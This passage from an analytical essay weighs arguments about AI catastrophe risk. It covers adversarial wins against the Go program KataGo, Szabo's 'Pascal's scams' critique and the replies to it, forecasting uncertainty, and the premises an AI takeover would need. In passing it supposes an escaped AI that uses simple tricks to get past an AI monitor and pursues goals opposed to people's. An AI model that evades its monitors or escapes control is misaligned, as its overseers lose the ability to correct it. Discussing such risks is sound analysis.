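These results are evidence against the idea that a superhuman AI has no weaknesses an ordinary person could exploit. But the researchers had a great advantage, because they could play as often as they liked against a copy of KataGo that did not learn between games. People might have the same advantage over a dangerous AI while testing copies of it before release, but probably not after it has escaped.

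The results also cast doubt on using one AI to guard another. If simple tricks can beat a program that plays Go far better than any human, they may also get past an AI monitor. An AI trying to escape might find such a trick faster than its developers.

### Pascal's scams

Even people who accept all this can doubt that the danger is likely enough to act on. Szabo raised that doubt in his 2012 essay *Pascal's scams*. The title refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth betting on God, even if God's existence is unlikely. Szabo described such scams as appeals to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. He confirmed in the comments that his criticism included believers in the Singularity.

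His first objection, reprinted in *Probability* (2013), is that people with poor evidence can't tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a billion. To someone who doesn't mind risk, a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1 billion is worth up to $1 million, while a one-in-a-billion chance is worth $1. A little new evidence could move the estimate from one to the other, and Szabo expected the estimate to fall more often than rise because people's imagination and biases had pushed it too high.

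He also objected that the consequences are as uncertain as the probabilities, so an attempt to prevent a disaster could make it worse. He added that believers often can't propose an affordable experiment that would change their estimate much, which is similar to his earlier complaint about designs that nobody can test.

The usual reply is that people who warn about AI don't rely on tiny probabilities. In *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, a 2012 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute had rejected such reasoning and thought the risks quite probable. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes the same point with later figures. The writer asked people working on AI safety how likely human extinction was in the next decade, and they gave answers such as 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%. The writer's own guess was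 about 1%, still a much larger risk than people accept from most new technologies.

People who give such figures aren't relying on tiny probabilities, but they can still be criticized for relying on weak evidence. Estimates from 1% to 99% don't suggest that anyone has measured the risk well. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a set of similar past events, as car insurers do, nor a precise model, as poker players do. They call the danger speculative because further research might show that the true risk is zero.

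The AI Futures Project answers that this is also true of risks that governments take seriously. A quarter of forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. In early 2020, many people dismissed the risk of a COVID-19 pandemic because it required unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread. Poor evidence is a reason to do more research and to prefer cheap precautions, but it doesn't make the risk small.

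Critics in the LessWrong discussion made the stronger objection that even if the danger is probable, a donation is worthwhile only if it has a reasonable chance of helping to prevent it. If the risk is 20% and a project has a one-in-a-million chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, the chance that the project saves the world is one in five million. Szabo's warning then applies to the project but not to the danger. A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* added that some arguments for preventing extinction also count septillions of people who might live in the distant future. That part of the argument can still depend on a very small probability.

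### What still has to be argued

The chess comparison shows that people can have good reason to expect a loss without being able to describe how it will happen. A critic who says that an AI couldn't defeat humanity because nobody can explain exactly how it would is making Humman's mistake.

Anyone who argues from chess that humanity would lose to a superintelligence also has to show that the AI would have goals that conflict with people's, that its abilities would matter outside games, that it could get enough resources, that people wouldn't notice and stop it in time, and that other AIs wouldn't change the outcome. If each of these five claims has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all are true is 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 3%. These numbers are only illustrative, and a disaster might happen without all five being true.

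Concluding from chess alone that humanity would lose is an example of the small-game fallacy, because unequal starting forces can reverse the result even in chess. It is the same mistake to feel safe because the world is more complicated than chess, while counting only the complications that help people. Showing that chess is too simple doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he argues separately for several of the steps the chess analogy leaves out, including in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares.

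Researchers can test some of these steps before a superintelligence exists. The UK institute could rerun its network test with the setup error fixed and a security team defending the network, then repeat it with AI tools for the defenders. If the attackers still won nearly every time, the lack of defenders in the original test would no longer be a good reason for reassurance.
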